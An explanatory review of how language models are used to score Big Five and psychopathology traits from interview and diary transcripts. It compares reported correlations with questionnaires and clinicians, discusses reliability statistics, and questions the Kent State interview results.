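# Language models as scorers of psychological traits from interview transcripts: reliability and validity

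## How does a language model turn a transcript into a trait score?

Personality traits are lasting tendencies in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. Psychologists usually use a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person shows each trait. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, which are programs like the one behind ChatGPT that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model is given the transcript of an interview or a diary entry, and it returns a number for how extraverted or anxious the speaker (the interviewee) is. The scorer is the model together with its prompt and settings, because changing any of these can change the number.

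### Traits and inventories

Most of these studies score the Big Five, the set of traits that personality psychologists use most. Openness is curiosity, imagination and a taste for new things. Conscientiousness is being organised and finishing what you start. Extraversion is sociability and energy, agreeableness is trust and consideration for others, and neuroticism is a tendency towards worry, anger and low mood. Each trait is a dimension, so a person gets five scores rather than an overall type.

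The standard instrument is an inventory, a list of statements that is the same for everyone, with a fixed key for turning answers into scores. Its makers have tested it on many people. The free IPIP-50 has fifty statements, ten per trait, while the Big Five Inventory-10 (BFI-10) has only two per trait. For extraversion these are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", and the respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing that one is reserved counts against extraversion, so the key subtracts that answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to "is reserved" and 3 to "is outgoing, sociable" gets a 2 and a 3, which average to an extraversion score of 2.5.

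A score of 2.5 can only be called low by comparison with a norm group, a large sample of people who filled in the same inventory. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) analysed 518 American adults whose BFI-10 extraversion averaged 3.03, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.09. A person at 2.5 is about half a standard deviation below that average. A proper norm group would represent some population, but this sample does not, because it pools firefighters, first-year students, people with multiple sclerosis and people recovering from injury or trauma, among others.

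### From word counts to prompts

Researchers tried to get trait scores from text long before chatbots. For decades, their main tool was software that counted how often a person used words from psychological categories, such as emotion words. They then related the counts to questionnaire scores. This method ignores context. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, give the example "I keep doing things I'm supposed to enjoy, but nothing lands anymore". Its one obvious emotion word is "enjoy", which suggests pleasure even though the speaker is describing its absence.

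Researchers then trained models on social media posts. Between 2007 and 2012, a Facebook application called myPersonality let users take a personality test and donate their posts to research, which provided the paired texts and scores needed for training. One of these trained models reached an average correlation of 0.37 with the questionnaires. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, skipped this training. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few sentences of instruction and 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users, and got an average correlation of 0.29. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring because the model gets only instructions, with no scored examples or further training. Studies of interviews followed in 2024. GPT-3.5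 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and current studies either average the scores from several newer models or train one on interviews. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, a recent study of spoken answers, describes this progression as a gain in how flexibly software can represent language, and warns that "flexibility alone does not guarantee measurement validity".

### One diary entry, from recording to number

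Ringwald and colleagues published their scoring prompt, so readers can follow an entry from recording to score. Their 108 participants recorded a short video on their phones each day for two or three weeks. They were asked to take about a minute to describe the day's most significant event, including what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Entries averaged 120 words.

Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the audio. The scorer therefore had only the words, without the speaker's face, tone of voice or pauses.

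The text then goes into a prompt with two blanks, one for the name of what is being scored and one for a list of its signs. Here the targets were five domains of psychological trouble, among them negative affectivity (a tendency to distress), detachment and antagonism, which lie close to the troubled ends of the Big Five. The prompt instructs the model to assess the participant's level of the domain from the diary entry, to "respond as if you are the participant", to attend to the listed signs, and to reason from context about how strongly the person experienced or expressed the domain. Scores run from 0 to 100, but the printed prompt doesn't describe what a 30 or a 70 would look like.

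A language model produces a score by predicting text rather than by adding up answers to a questionnaire. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, including the digits of a score. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice. Ringwald and colleagues set it to zero, so the model takes the most probable continuation each time. If that is "62", the model returns 62. Some models write out a chain of reasoning first, but the final number still comes from the same process.

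Suppose an entry describes a quarrel with a sister, after which the speaker lay awake going over it. (The entry and its scores are invented.) The six models in the study, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, might rate its negative affectivity at 55, 58, 62, 65, 68 and 70. The average, 63, is the score for that day. With about fifteen entries per person, five domains and six models, this produces around 450 ratings per participant. A statistical model then separates each person's usual level, which resembles a trait, from daily fluctuations. These usual levels correlated with the participants' own daily questionnaires at 0.42 on average.

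Averaging the scores that six models give the same text partly cancels errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all six share. In a companion study of Big Five scores, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) found that the average over seven commercial models agreed with self-report better than single models did. Averaging several calls to one model, as Peters and Matz did with three, reduces only the randomness in that model's scores.

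Studies differ at every step of this process, sometimes in ways that should affect the scores. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, removed punctuation and common English "stopwords" from their interviews before scoring. Many standard stopword lists include "I" and "not", and removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The 2026 study of 518 interviews prompted with the intact conversation, including the interviewer's questions.

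### Three designs

The most common method is to prompt the model for one direct rating per trait. Zhu, Jin and Coifman tell the model to act as an expert psychologist. They give it a few facets of each trait and request five scores between 1 and 5, to the nearest tenth. A score of 2 means the interviewee's answers align weakly with the facets, and a 4 means they align strongly. Small choices in such a prompt determine what the model scores. The underlying theory gives each trait six facets, but the prompt lists only three for openness (fantasy, aesthetics and values). It leaves out intellectual curiosity, which many psychologists consider central to the trait. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, another direct-rating study, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot hold twenty short conversations with each of 33 people. A separate model then rated all twenty transcripts together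 on a scale from 0 to 120.

Alternatively, the model can fill in an inventory, statement by statement, as if it were the interviewee. An early study, *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment* (Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 an interview transcript and a single question, and told it to answer "as if you were the speaker" on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question had a new session so that the order could not influence the answers. The full method fed 135 such answers into a further statistical model. A simpler version that only summed the model's answers to an eight-item depression questionnaire still came closer to people's real totals than asking the model for the total directly, with an average squared error of 24 against 33.

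In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then received each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as if it were the interviewee. Zhu, Jin and Coifman instead had their models complete the BFI-10 in the role of an outside psychologist.

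When a model answers an inventory item by item, researchers can score its answers with the inventory's own key, and anyone can check the arithmetic from item answers to trait score. Using the inventory's norm group is more doubtful, because those people described themselves, and a model's answers may not spread over the scale as theirs do. Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data*, combined model ratings with people's own answers. Chinese secondary-school students filled in a depression scale and also wrote an essay and twelve sentence completions. A model scored each text under four different prompts, and the researchers treated the 52 resulting ratings as candidate items, keeping those that added the most information to the 19 items the students had answered themselves.

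The remaining design is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on transcripts from people with known questionnaire scores until its output comes close to those scores. Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80 per cent of the 518 interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation with self-report reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, whereas prompting alone gave weak and uneven results. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports that, for written answers, fine-tuned scores were the most valid and zero-shot scores the least, although every method showed some validity.

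Fine-tuning a model on transcripts paired with questionnaire scores teaches it how people who talk in a certain way tend to rate themselves, which is hard to put in a prompt. It requires several hundred people who have already taken the questionnaire, and the resulting model may not work as well on a different kind of interview. The model also learns to reproduce the questionnaire's scores, including the effects of any flaws in the questionnaire.

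The diary prompt does not exactly fit any of these categories, because the model gives a single rating per domain but answers in the participant's voice.

### Reliability, validity, correlation, agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement under other acceptable conditions, such as a second run, another model or a new interview. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the trait. A scorer can be highly reliable but have little validity. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), three runs of one model over the same interviews gave nearly the same trait scores, with intraclass correlations between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect reliability. Yet none of the models tested produced trait scores that correlated with self-report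 above 0.25.

Correlation and absolute agreement also come apart, and the literature on transcript scoring mixes them up more often than it should. Two scorers correlate when their scores rise and fall together. They agree absolutely when they give the same person the same number. The usual correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

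where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two scores of person $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the scorers' averages. The formula subtracts each scorer's average and divides by each scorer's spread. So a scorer can add two points to everyone, or squeeze all its scores into half the range, and $r$ stays exactly the same.

Here are five made-up people with extraversion scores from 1 to 5:

| Person | Scorer A | Scorer B | Gap |
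|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Chloe | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Dev | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Ella | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Scorer B's score is always 3 plus half of Scorer A's, so their correlation is 1. But the two scores differ by 1.9 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scorer A puts one person above the midpoint of 3, and Scorer B puts all five above it. An intraclass correlation that counts differences in level as error is 0.21. A researcher who only wants to know whether extraverts earn more could use either scorer, but someone who sorts people by a cut-off score could not treat the two as interchangeable.

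In the chatbot experiment by Matšenas and colleagues, too, extraversion had the highest correlation with the IPIP-50 of any trait (0.58), but the two methods still put people at significantly different levels. Matšenas and colleagues call the scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism "statistically equivalent" because the differences were not significant. That is too strong a claim for a sample of 33 people, and they acknowledge that the conscientiousness result may reflect the small sample.

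A model can also get a group's average trait score nearly right without showing who is higher or lower on the trait. In the 102 interviews that Zhu, Jin and Coifman scored with GPT-4o mini, the average direct rating of conscientiousness was within 0.16 points of the average questionnaire score, but the correlation between individual ratings and questionnaire scores was −0.02.

A language model's trait score must be repeatable to count as a measurement. It should stay about the same when the call, the model, the wording of the prompt or the day of the interview changes, and setting the temperature to zero helps at most with variation between calls. The score is also hard to interpret. A 2.5 on a personality inventory gets its meaning from a scoring key and a norm group, but a model's zero-shot score of 63 has neither, and models differ in how high they score and which numbers they favour.

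Open interviews lack an inventory's fixed items. Everyone who takes the BFI-10 has to say whether they get nervous easily, but in an open interview one person may talk about a divorce and another about a kitchen renovation. The scorer returns five scores for each, based on different kinds of evidence. It is also unclear how much a correlation with an inventory proves, since inventories are self-reports and people may answer them in ways that make them look good. Matšenas and colleagues, who used an inventory as their "gold standard", admit that this makes the validation "inherently circular".

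## How closely do the scores match questionnaires and clinicians' ratings?

Researchers usually check a model by correlating its scores with the interviewees' questionnaire answers. For personality traits, the published correlations run from slightly below zero to above 0.7, and both extremes come from the same set of interviews. Agreement with clinicians is often higher, largely because they judged the same words as the model.

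A correlation can be translated into how often the scorer and the questionnaire place a person in the same half of a group, higher or lower, on some trait. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 50 per cent of people fall in the same half by chance when the correlation is 0. This rises to 56 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, 64 per cent at 0.42 and 76 per cent at 0.72.

Correlations near 1 are unlikely, because even people who know each other well disagree about what someone is like. The meta-analyses that Ringwald and colleagues cite found that self-ratings of psychological problems correlate with ratings by others at 0.43 to 0.45. A model that reaches 0.4 from a transcript therefore agrees with self-ratings about as well as a friend or relative does.

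### Diaries and streams of thought

The best results for zero-shot scoring of everyday talk come from Wright and colleagues, who used daily video diaries and recordings in which people said whatever came to mind. They report that the models' Big Five scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as friends' and relatives' ratings did in earlier research. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, so they reflected more than how people answer personality questionnaires.

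The University of Michigan's press release on the work, *Say what's on your mind*, goes further than the study. It opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends, but later states that the researchers did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The researchers compared their correlations with figures from other studies, which had different participants and questionnaires. The release gives the total number of participants as just over 160, which is small for such a broad claim.

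Ringwald and colleagues then scored the diaries for psychological trouble rather than the Big Five. They used the same sample as the diary half of the Wright study, so the two papers' results are not independent. The 108 speakers, aged 18 to 40, were everyone who enrolled in the video part of a larger study of 311 adults. The researchers had recruited the larger sample to balance people with and without a history of mental health treatment. Each evening the speakers also rated themselves on 81 statements such as "I worried about being abandoned".

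The models' scores for a person's usual level had an average correlation of 0.42 with the daily questionnaires. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 across domains and were highest for negative affectivity. The researchers also tested whether the model's score rose on days when a person reported more trouble than usual. The mean correlation for these changes within one person was weaker, at 0.28, but a minute of talk about one event gives little evidence about a whole day.

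The mean correlation for usual levels fell to 0.28 when the comparison was a general inventory of problematic personality traits, which participants had filled in before the diaries began. The drop matters for anyone who wants a trait score. The diaries and the daily questionnaires covered the same two or three weeks, so someone having a bad month would have sounded distressed in one and reported distress in the other, whereas the inventory covered the person in general. Ringwald and colleagues compare their 0.42 with the 0.43 to 0.45 for friends, relatives and clinicians, but those figures mostly come from general questionnaires, so the 0.28 is arguably the fairer comparison.

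Both figures are also imprecise. With 108 people, a single correlation of 0.42 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.56, and one of 0.28 has an interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.45.

### The Kent State interviews

The least favourable results come from Kent State University, where researchers pooled interviews from five earlier studies of how people cope with stress. Of the 555 interviewees, 518 had completed the ten-item BFI-10 inventory in the same session. The interviewer asked each person to list everything they had done the day before, then asked about a difficult situation in their life, how they were coping with it, and one recent bad and one recent good event. Interviewees spoke for up to three minutes on each topic, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words.

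Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, gave these transcripts to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model first estimated the interviewee's answers to the ten inventory statements. The correlations with the real answers ranged from −0.18 for "has few artistic interests" to 0.27 for "tends to be lazy". The models then rated the five traits directly. The correlations were highest for conscientiousness, at 0.15 to 0.25 depending on the model. They ranged from −0.04 to 0.16 for agreeableness, and were all within about 0.11 of zero for neuroticism, openness and extraversion.

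Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not help. The researchers also sorted people into low, moderate and high groups on each trait and computed Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The highest kappa for any model and trait was 0.11.

In the 2026 article, Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on the same people and got correlations between −0.09 and 0.16. Fine-tuning gave completely different numbers. The table includes both fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers trained with identical settings and tested on about 104 people:

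| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 1 | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

With 104 test cases, a correlation between about -0.19 and 0.19 could plausibly be due to chance, so the negative values for openness are best treated as zero. The drop in the extraversion correlation from 0.39 to 0.17 shows how much two training runs on the same data can differ.

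A cheaper method also did well. The researchers used an embedding model to turn each text into a long list of numbers reflecting its content, then fitted an ordinary regression to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers. With OpenAI's larger embedding model, this method reached 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness.

These results are hard to reconcile with an earlier preprint from the same group, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025). There the researchers also tried prompting, fine-tuning smaller models and regression on embeddings, but every correlation stayed below 0.26. One of the embedding models they tested, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, reached 0.48 for conscientiousness and 0.45 for agreeableness in the 2026 article. Both papers describe semi-structured interviews paired with Big Five scores, apparently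 the same ones. If so, the split of the data or the details of the regression changed the correlation for conscientiousness by more than 0.2. The 2026 article relies on a single split into training and test groups, and the researchers warn that the estimates may depend on it.

### Group discussions, job interviews and life stories

Other kinds of talk give results between these two. In *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), 363 people took part in short online group discussions like those in assessment centres, where employers have candidates work through simulated tasks. Software transcribed the recordings and identified the speakers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each participant. The ratings' correlations with trait tests were 0.20 for openness, 0.12 to 0.16 for extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness.

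Those correlations are low, but this study has a control that the Kent State papers lack. Eight trained people rated the same traits from 100 of the discussion transcripts, and the researchers averaged four raters' scores for each transcript. For most traits, the model's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the tests than the human raters' did. The researchers call the model's correlations "descriptively higher", meaning that they don't present the difference as statistically established. Still, since trained raters did no better with the same transcripts, the correlations are most likely low because a short group task reveals little about its members.

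Job interviews can be designed to reveal more about personality. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, used recordings of 685 people who answered eight questions on camera for a fictitious management traineeship. Personality experts wrote four of the questions to draw out facets of extraversion, such as sociability and liveliness, and four to draw out facets of conscientiousness, such as diligence. Participants filled in the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a rearranged Big Five, and trained observers rated them from the videos.

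Without any training on these interviews, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted personality about as well as a model that the researchers had trained on them, and sometimes better. Their accuracy differed more between the two traits than the trained model's did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that employers should be careful about using such scores in hiring.

Matšenas and colleagues found higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.58, between scores from chatbot conversations and a 50-item inventory. They suggest that a chatbot can probe further when an answer is ambiguous. But with 33 participants, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64. For Facebook posts, *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, even after averaging two models' scores over two years of posts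 and adjusting for error in the questionnaire.

Training on scored examples usually helps, even with an older model. *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews* fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on life stories told by 1,409 older adults, and the model's predictions correlated above 0.40 with established personality measures. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* studied written answers and traced part of the scorers' accuracy to the writing prompts. Prompts designed for a particular trait produced more material relevant to that trait than generic prompts did, and the scores then agreed better with self-report.

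Zero-shot scorers don't always outperform earlier software. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and four smaller open models could classify writers as high or low on each Big Five trait from their texts. None of the models did better than the strongest systems from before large language models.

### Agreement with clinicians

Correlations with clinicians' ratings can be much higher. In *Explaining GPT-4's schema of depression* (2024), Ganesan and colleagues had people describe their depression in a few sentences. GPT-4's ratings of these descriptions correlated 0.81 with experts' ratings but only 0.46 with the writers' own questionnaires. For depression and post-traumatic stress scored from diagnostic interviews, Ringwald and colleagues cite accuracies of 0.73 to 0.94 against clinicians' ratings and self-reports. Diagnostic interviewers go through the symptoms one by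 one, so the transcript contains nearly all the information needed for the rating.

The model's scores correlate more strongly with the experts' ratings (0.81) than with the questionnaire (0.46) because the experts and the model read the same text. If someone played down their sleeplessness that day, both missed it, and if someone wrote dramatically, both probably rated them higher. These shared errors raise the correlation between the model and the experts, while the questionnaire has different errors.

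A small model of the scores makes this precise. Write $T$ for the person's true level and $w$ for whatever is peculiar to one interview, such as the mood of the day or a topic that never came up. The scorer adds its own error $s$, the clinician adds $c$ and the questionnaire adds $q$:

$$S = T + w + s \qquad C = T + w + c \qquad Q = T + q$$

In an invented example, $T$ and $w$ each have a variance of 1, each of the other errors has a variance of 0.5, and all are independent. The scorer's and clinician's scores share $T$ and $w$, which have a combined variance of 2, and each score has a total variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 2/2.5, or 0.80. The scorer and the questionnaire share only $T$, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2.5 \times 1.5}$, or 0.52. If the clinician had judged a different interview with the same person, the scorer and clinician would also share only $T$, and their correlation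 would be 1/2.5, or 0.40, even though the scorer was the same.

Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' scores with clinical ratings by doctoral trainees, who had carried out structured interviews at the start of the study. This was a harder test because the models saw only the later diaries. The correlation was 0.54 for negative affectivity, 0.32 for disinhibition (acting on impulse) and 0.28 for detachment. It was below 0.15 for antagonism and for anankastia, a rigid and perfectionistic style. For these last two traits, the correlations for the participants' own daily questionnaires were also low, below 0.12, so the weakness isn't peculiar to language models. A one-minute diary entry about the day's main event, or an evening questionnaire, may capture distress more readily than hostility or rigidity.

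Personality scoring also differs between judging a text and judging a person. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.83 for scorers trained to predict people's direct evaluations of the written answers rather than the writers' self-reports. Zhang and colleagues collected both self-ratings and observer ratings because Hickman and colleagues had found that trained models agree much better with observers than with self-reports.

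High agreement with a clinician who judged the same interview is still useful, because it means a model can take over rating interviews that someone has already designed and carried out. But this agreement can't show that the interview brought out the right information.

### Why the results disagree

The table collects the main figures. Each row that names several traits or domains gives the range across them.

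| Study | Material | People | Scorer | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 one-minute diaries each | 108 | Average of six models, zero-shot | Daily questionnaires | 0.32 to 0.61, mean 0.42 |
| The same | The same | 108 | The same | General inventory | Mean 0.28 |
| The same | The same | 108 | The same | Clinicians, from another interview | Below 0.15 to 0.54 |
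| Matšenas and colleagues | Twenty short chatbot conversations each | 33 | One model, zero-shot | 50-item inventory | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| *From Tasks to Traits* | Online group discussion | 363 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | Tests of the Big Five | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Stress interview | 518 | Four single models, zero-shot | BFI-10 traits | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Stress interview | 518 | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | BFI-10 traits | −0.09 to 0.16 |
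| The same | Stress interview | About 104 in the test group | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | BFI-10 traits | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews* | Life story | 1,409 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Established personality measures | Above 0.40 |

The results from the diaries and the Kent State interviews conflict most sharply, since both studies used zero-shot prompts on transcripts of people talking about their lives. The amount of text can't explain the conflict, because fifteen diary entries of 120 words come to about 1,800 words per person, well under the Kent State average.

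The topic probably matters more. A two-week diary covers many ordinary days, and speakers are prompted directly to describe how they behaved and felt. The Kent State interview takes place in one sitting, and much of it is about something stressful. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models score a passing state as a lasting trait. In their example, a student had just been through a week of sorority recruitment, with dinners, dancing and new friends. GPT-5 mini gave her 4.5 for extraversion, while she had given herself 2.0. However, Wright and colleagues got good agreement from streams of thought as well as from diaries, so the method can work even when people don't talk about many separate days.

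The samples differ too. The diary researchers balanced people with and without a history of treatment, so their participants varied a lot in how troubled they were, and correlations rise when people differ more. Distress is also probably easier to hear than openness in someone's account of the day.

Averaging over models explains little. If each of $k$ models correlates $r$ with the questionnaire and $\rho$ with the other models, their average correlates

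$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

with the questionnaire. Agreement between the Kent State models on the five traits was 0.54 to 0.76. Taking $\rho$ as 0.65, an average of six such models would multiply the correlation by about 1.19. The best zero-shot result, 0.25, would become 0.30, and the many values near zero would stay there.

The brief inventory also explains a small part of the low correlations. It has only two statements per trait, so its scores are noisy, and that noise lowers any correlation with them. Correcting for it would raise GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.16 to about 0.19.

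The way the transcripts were prepared doesn't seem to explain the low correlations. For their 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and English stopwords before giving it to the models, which may therefore have read interviews without words such as "not". This is uncertain, because the group's July 2025 preprint gives the same highest and lowest item correlations but doesn't mention stopwords. GPT-5 mini allows a rough check, because the group used it again in 2026 on the intact conversations, including the interviewer's questions. Its correlations were similar on the stripped and intact text, at 0.20 and 0.16 for conscientiousness, 0.06 and 0.07 for agreeableness, and −0.11 and −0.09 for extraversion.

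### Two doubts about the Kent State data

Two other explanations are inferences from the published numbers, and none of the Kent State papers tests them.

The fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise which group a speaker belonged to. The 518 interviewees came from five separate groups, such as firefighters and first-year students, and a reader can usually tell the group from the transcript because the questions were about the person's own situation. If average questionnaire scores differed between groups, a model could do well by identifying the group and predicting a score near that group's average. A random split into training and test sets wouldn't expose this, since every group would normally appear in both.

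One result fits that idea: the embedding regression reached 0.58 for conscientiousness when the researchers trained it on only 82 people, but 0.48 when they used all 414. Learning the subtle verbal signs of a trait should take many examples, whereas learning to tell firefighters from students takes few. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that the score fell because they never tuned the regression's settings.

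Group membership alone could produce a correlation of 0.72 only if differences between the groups made up about half of all the variation in conscientiousness scores (0.72 squared is 0.52). Real personality differences between firefighters and students are unlikely to be that large. So either the model learned much more than group membership, or something besides personality separates the groups' scores, such as a difference in how the five original studies recorded the questionnaire. The researchers could check this quickly by computing the correlations within each group, or by training on four groups and testing on the fifth.

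The second doubt is about how the questionnaire itself was scored. In the item tables of *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the statement "is outgoing, sociable" has a negative correlation for all four models, between −0.02 and −0.06. All the confidence intervals include zero, so the negative sign means nothing by itself. The lack of a positive correlation is surprising, because sociability should be among the easier traits to infer from how people describe their week, and extraversion had the highest correlation of any trait in the chatbot conversations.

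Other numbers in the same data are also odd. The average interviewee scored 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, below the midpoint of 3, although people generally rate themselves above the midpoint on both. The models' errors on some statements are also implausibly large. GPT-5 mini's estimates for "tends to be lazy" missed the real answers by 2.55 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, while a scorer that always answered 3 could never miss by more than 2. The average error exceeds 2 in four of the 40 pairings of model and statement, which involve "is reserved", "tends to be lazy" (twice) and "tends to find fault with others". The inventory's key reverse-scores all of these statements, and such errors would appear if the data file and the models recorded them in opposite directions.

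However, a reversal of all the scores can't fully explain these results. It would only turn −0.04 into 0.04, and "tends to be lazy" also produced the highest positive correlation in the study. A reversal in only some of the five groups would fit more of the results, since it would cancel out real agreement in the pooled data and create large artificial differences between groups that a fine-tuned model could learn. The student's case is ambiguous because reversing her scores would bring extraversion and agreeableness close to the model's ratings but move neuroticism further away. Someone with access to the original questionnaires could quickly determine whether any scores were reversed.

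Until then, the Kent State results are weak evidence about both methods. The near-zero correlations may understate how well zero-shot scoring can work on an interview, and the 0.72 may overstate how well fine-tuning can work.

### Which models the studies tested

Most of these studies lag behind the newest models. The video-interview study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Facebook study used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the assessment-centre study, published in August 2026, used Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes a study of how chatbots express and recognise personality. The newest model in that study was Gemini 2.5. The six models that scored the diaries date from 2025, and GPT-5 was the best of them. Park, Zou and colleagues' study of two-hour interviews is the exception, as its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

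Better models may well score transcripts more accurately, but the gain depends on how much the transcript reveals about the trait. In the group discussions, the trained human readers were mostly no more accurate than the model. On the Kent State interviews, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 mini for conscientiousness (0.20 against 0.25) and agreeableness (0.06 against 0.13).

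## Would the same person get the same score again?

Traits change slowly, so repeated measurements of the same person should give roughly the same score. Researchers check this for an inventory by giving it to the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and correlating the results. Scoring with a language model involves more steps that can be repeated, and each can change the score for a different reason.

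| What changes | What stays the same | Why the score might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the prompt just runs again | Transcript, prompt, model | Chance in the model's choice of text |
| The wording of the prompt | Transcript, model | The model reacts to phrasing that shouldn't matter |
| The model | Transcript, prompt | Two models read the same words differently |
| The stretch of talk | Person, day, scorer | The topic or the amount of talk affects the score |
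| The day | Person, scorer | Mood, recent events, or a real change in the person |

Most studies that report a repeatability figure have only run the same prompt again.

### Running the same prompt again

At Kent State, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 50 of the interviewees three times, shuffling the segments of each interview each time. The intraclass correlations were 1.00 for conscientiousness, 0.97 for extraversion, 0.95 for neuroticism, 0.88 for openness and 0.81 for agreeableness. The model's answers to single inventory statements were less repeatable, with correlations from 0.93 for "is outgoing, sociable" to 0.61 for "has few artistic interests".

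For *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, researchers ran each prompt ten times on the Facebook posts of 1,214 Italian adults. A single run of Gemini 1.5 Pro had an intraclass correlation of about 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the trait and the year of posts. GPT-4o was less steady, at 0.64 to 0.89. Averaging fixes this cheaply. If one run has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ runs has

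$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. GPT-4o's lowest figure, 0.641, becomes 0.947 with ten runs, exactly what the researchers found.

Some papers, including a July 2025 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, call this test–retest reliability. The name is misleading because in psychology it means that the same people took the test on two occasions, whereas here only the software's scoring was repeated. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a study of models that graded clinical summaries, uses the term in the same way. Even this narrow kind of repeatability depends on the statistic reported. Across five runs, every model in that study had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, fell as low as 0.32.

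High rerun agreement is also easy to get, because a temperature of zero should make reruns nearly identical whatever the quality of the scores. Even a program that only counted the letters in each transcript would have perfect rerun agreement.

### Changing the model or the prompt

Agreement drops when a different model scores the same transcript. The intraclass correlations between GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and DeepSeek were 0.54 to 0.76 for the Kent State interviewees' traits, highest for neuroticism and conscientiousness. For single inventory statements, they ranged from near zero to about 0.26. This weakens the case for having a model fill in an inventory item by item.

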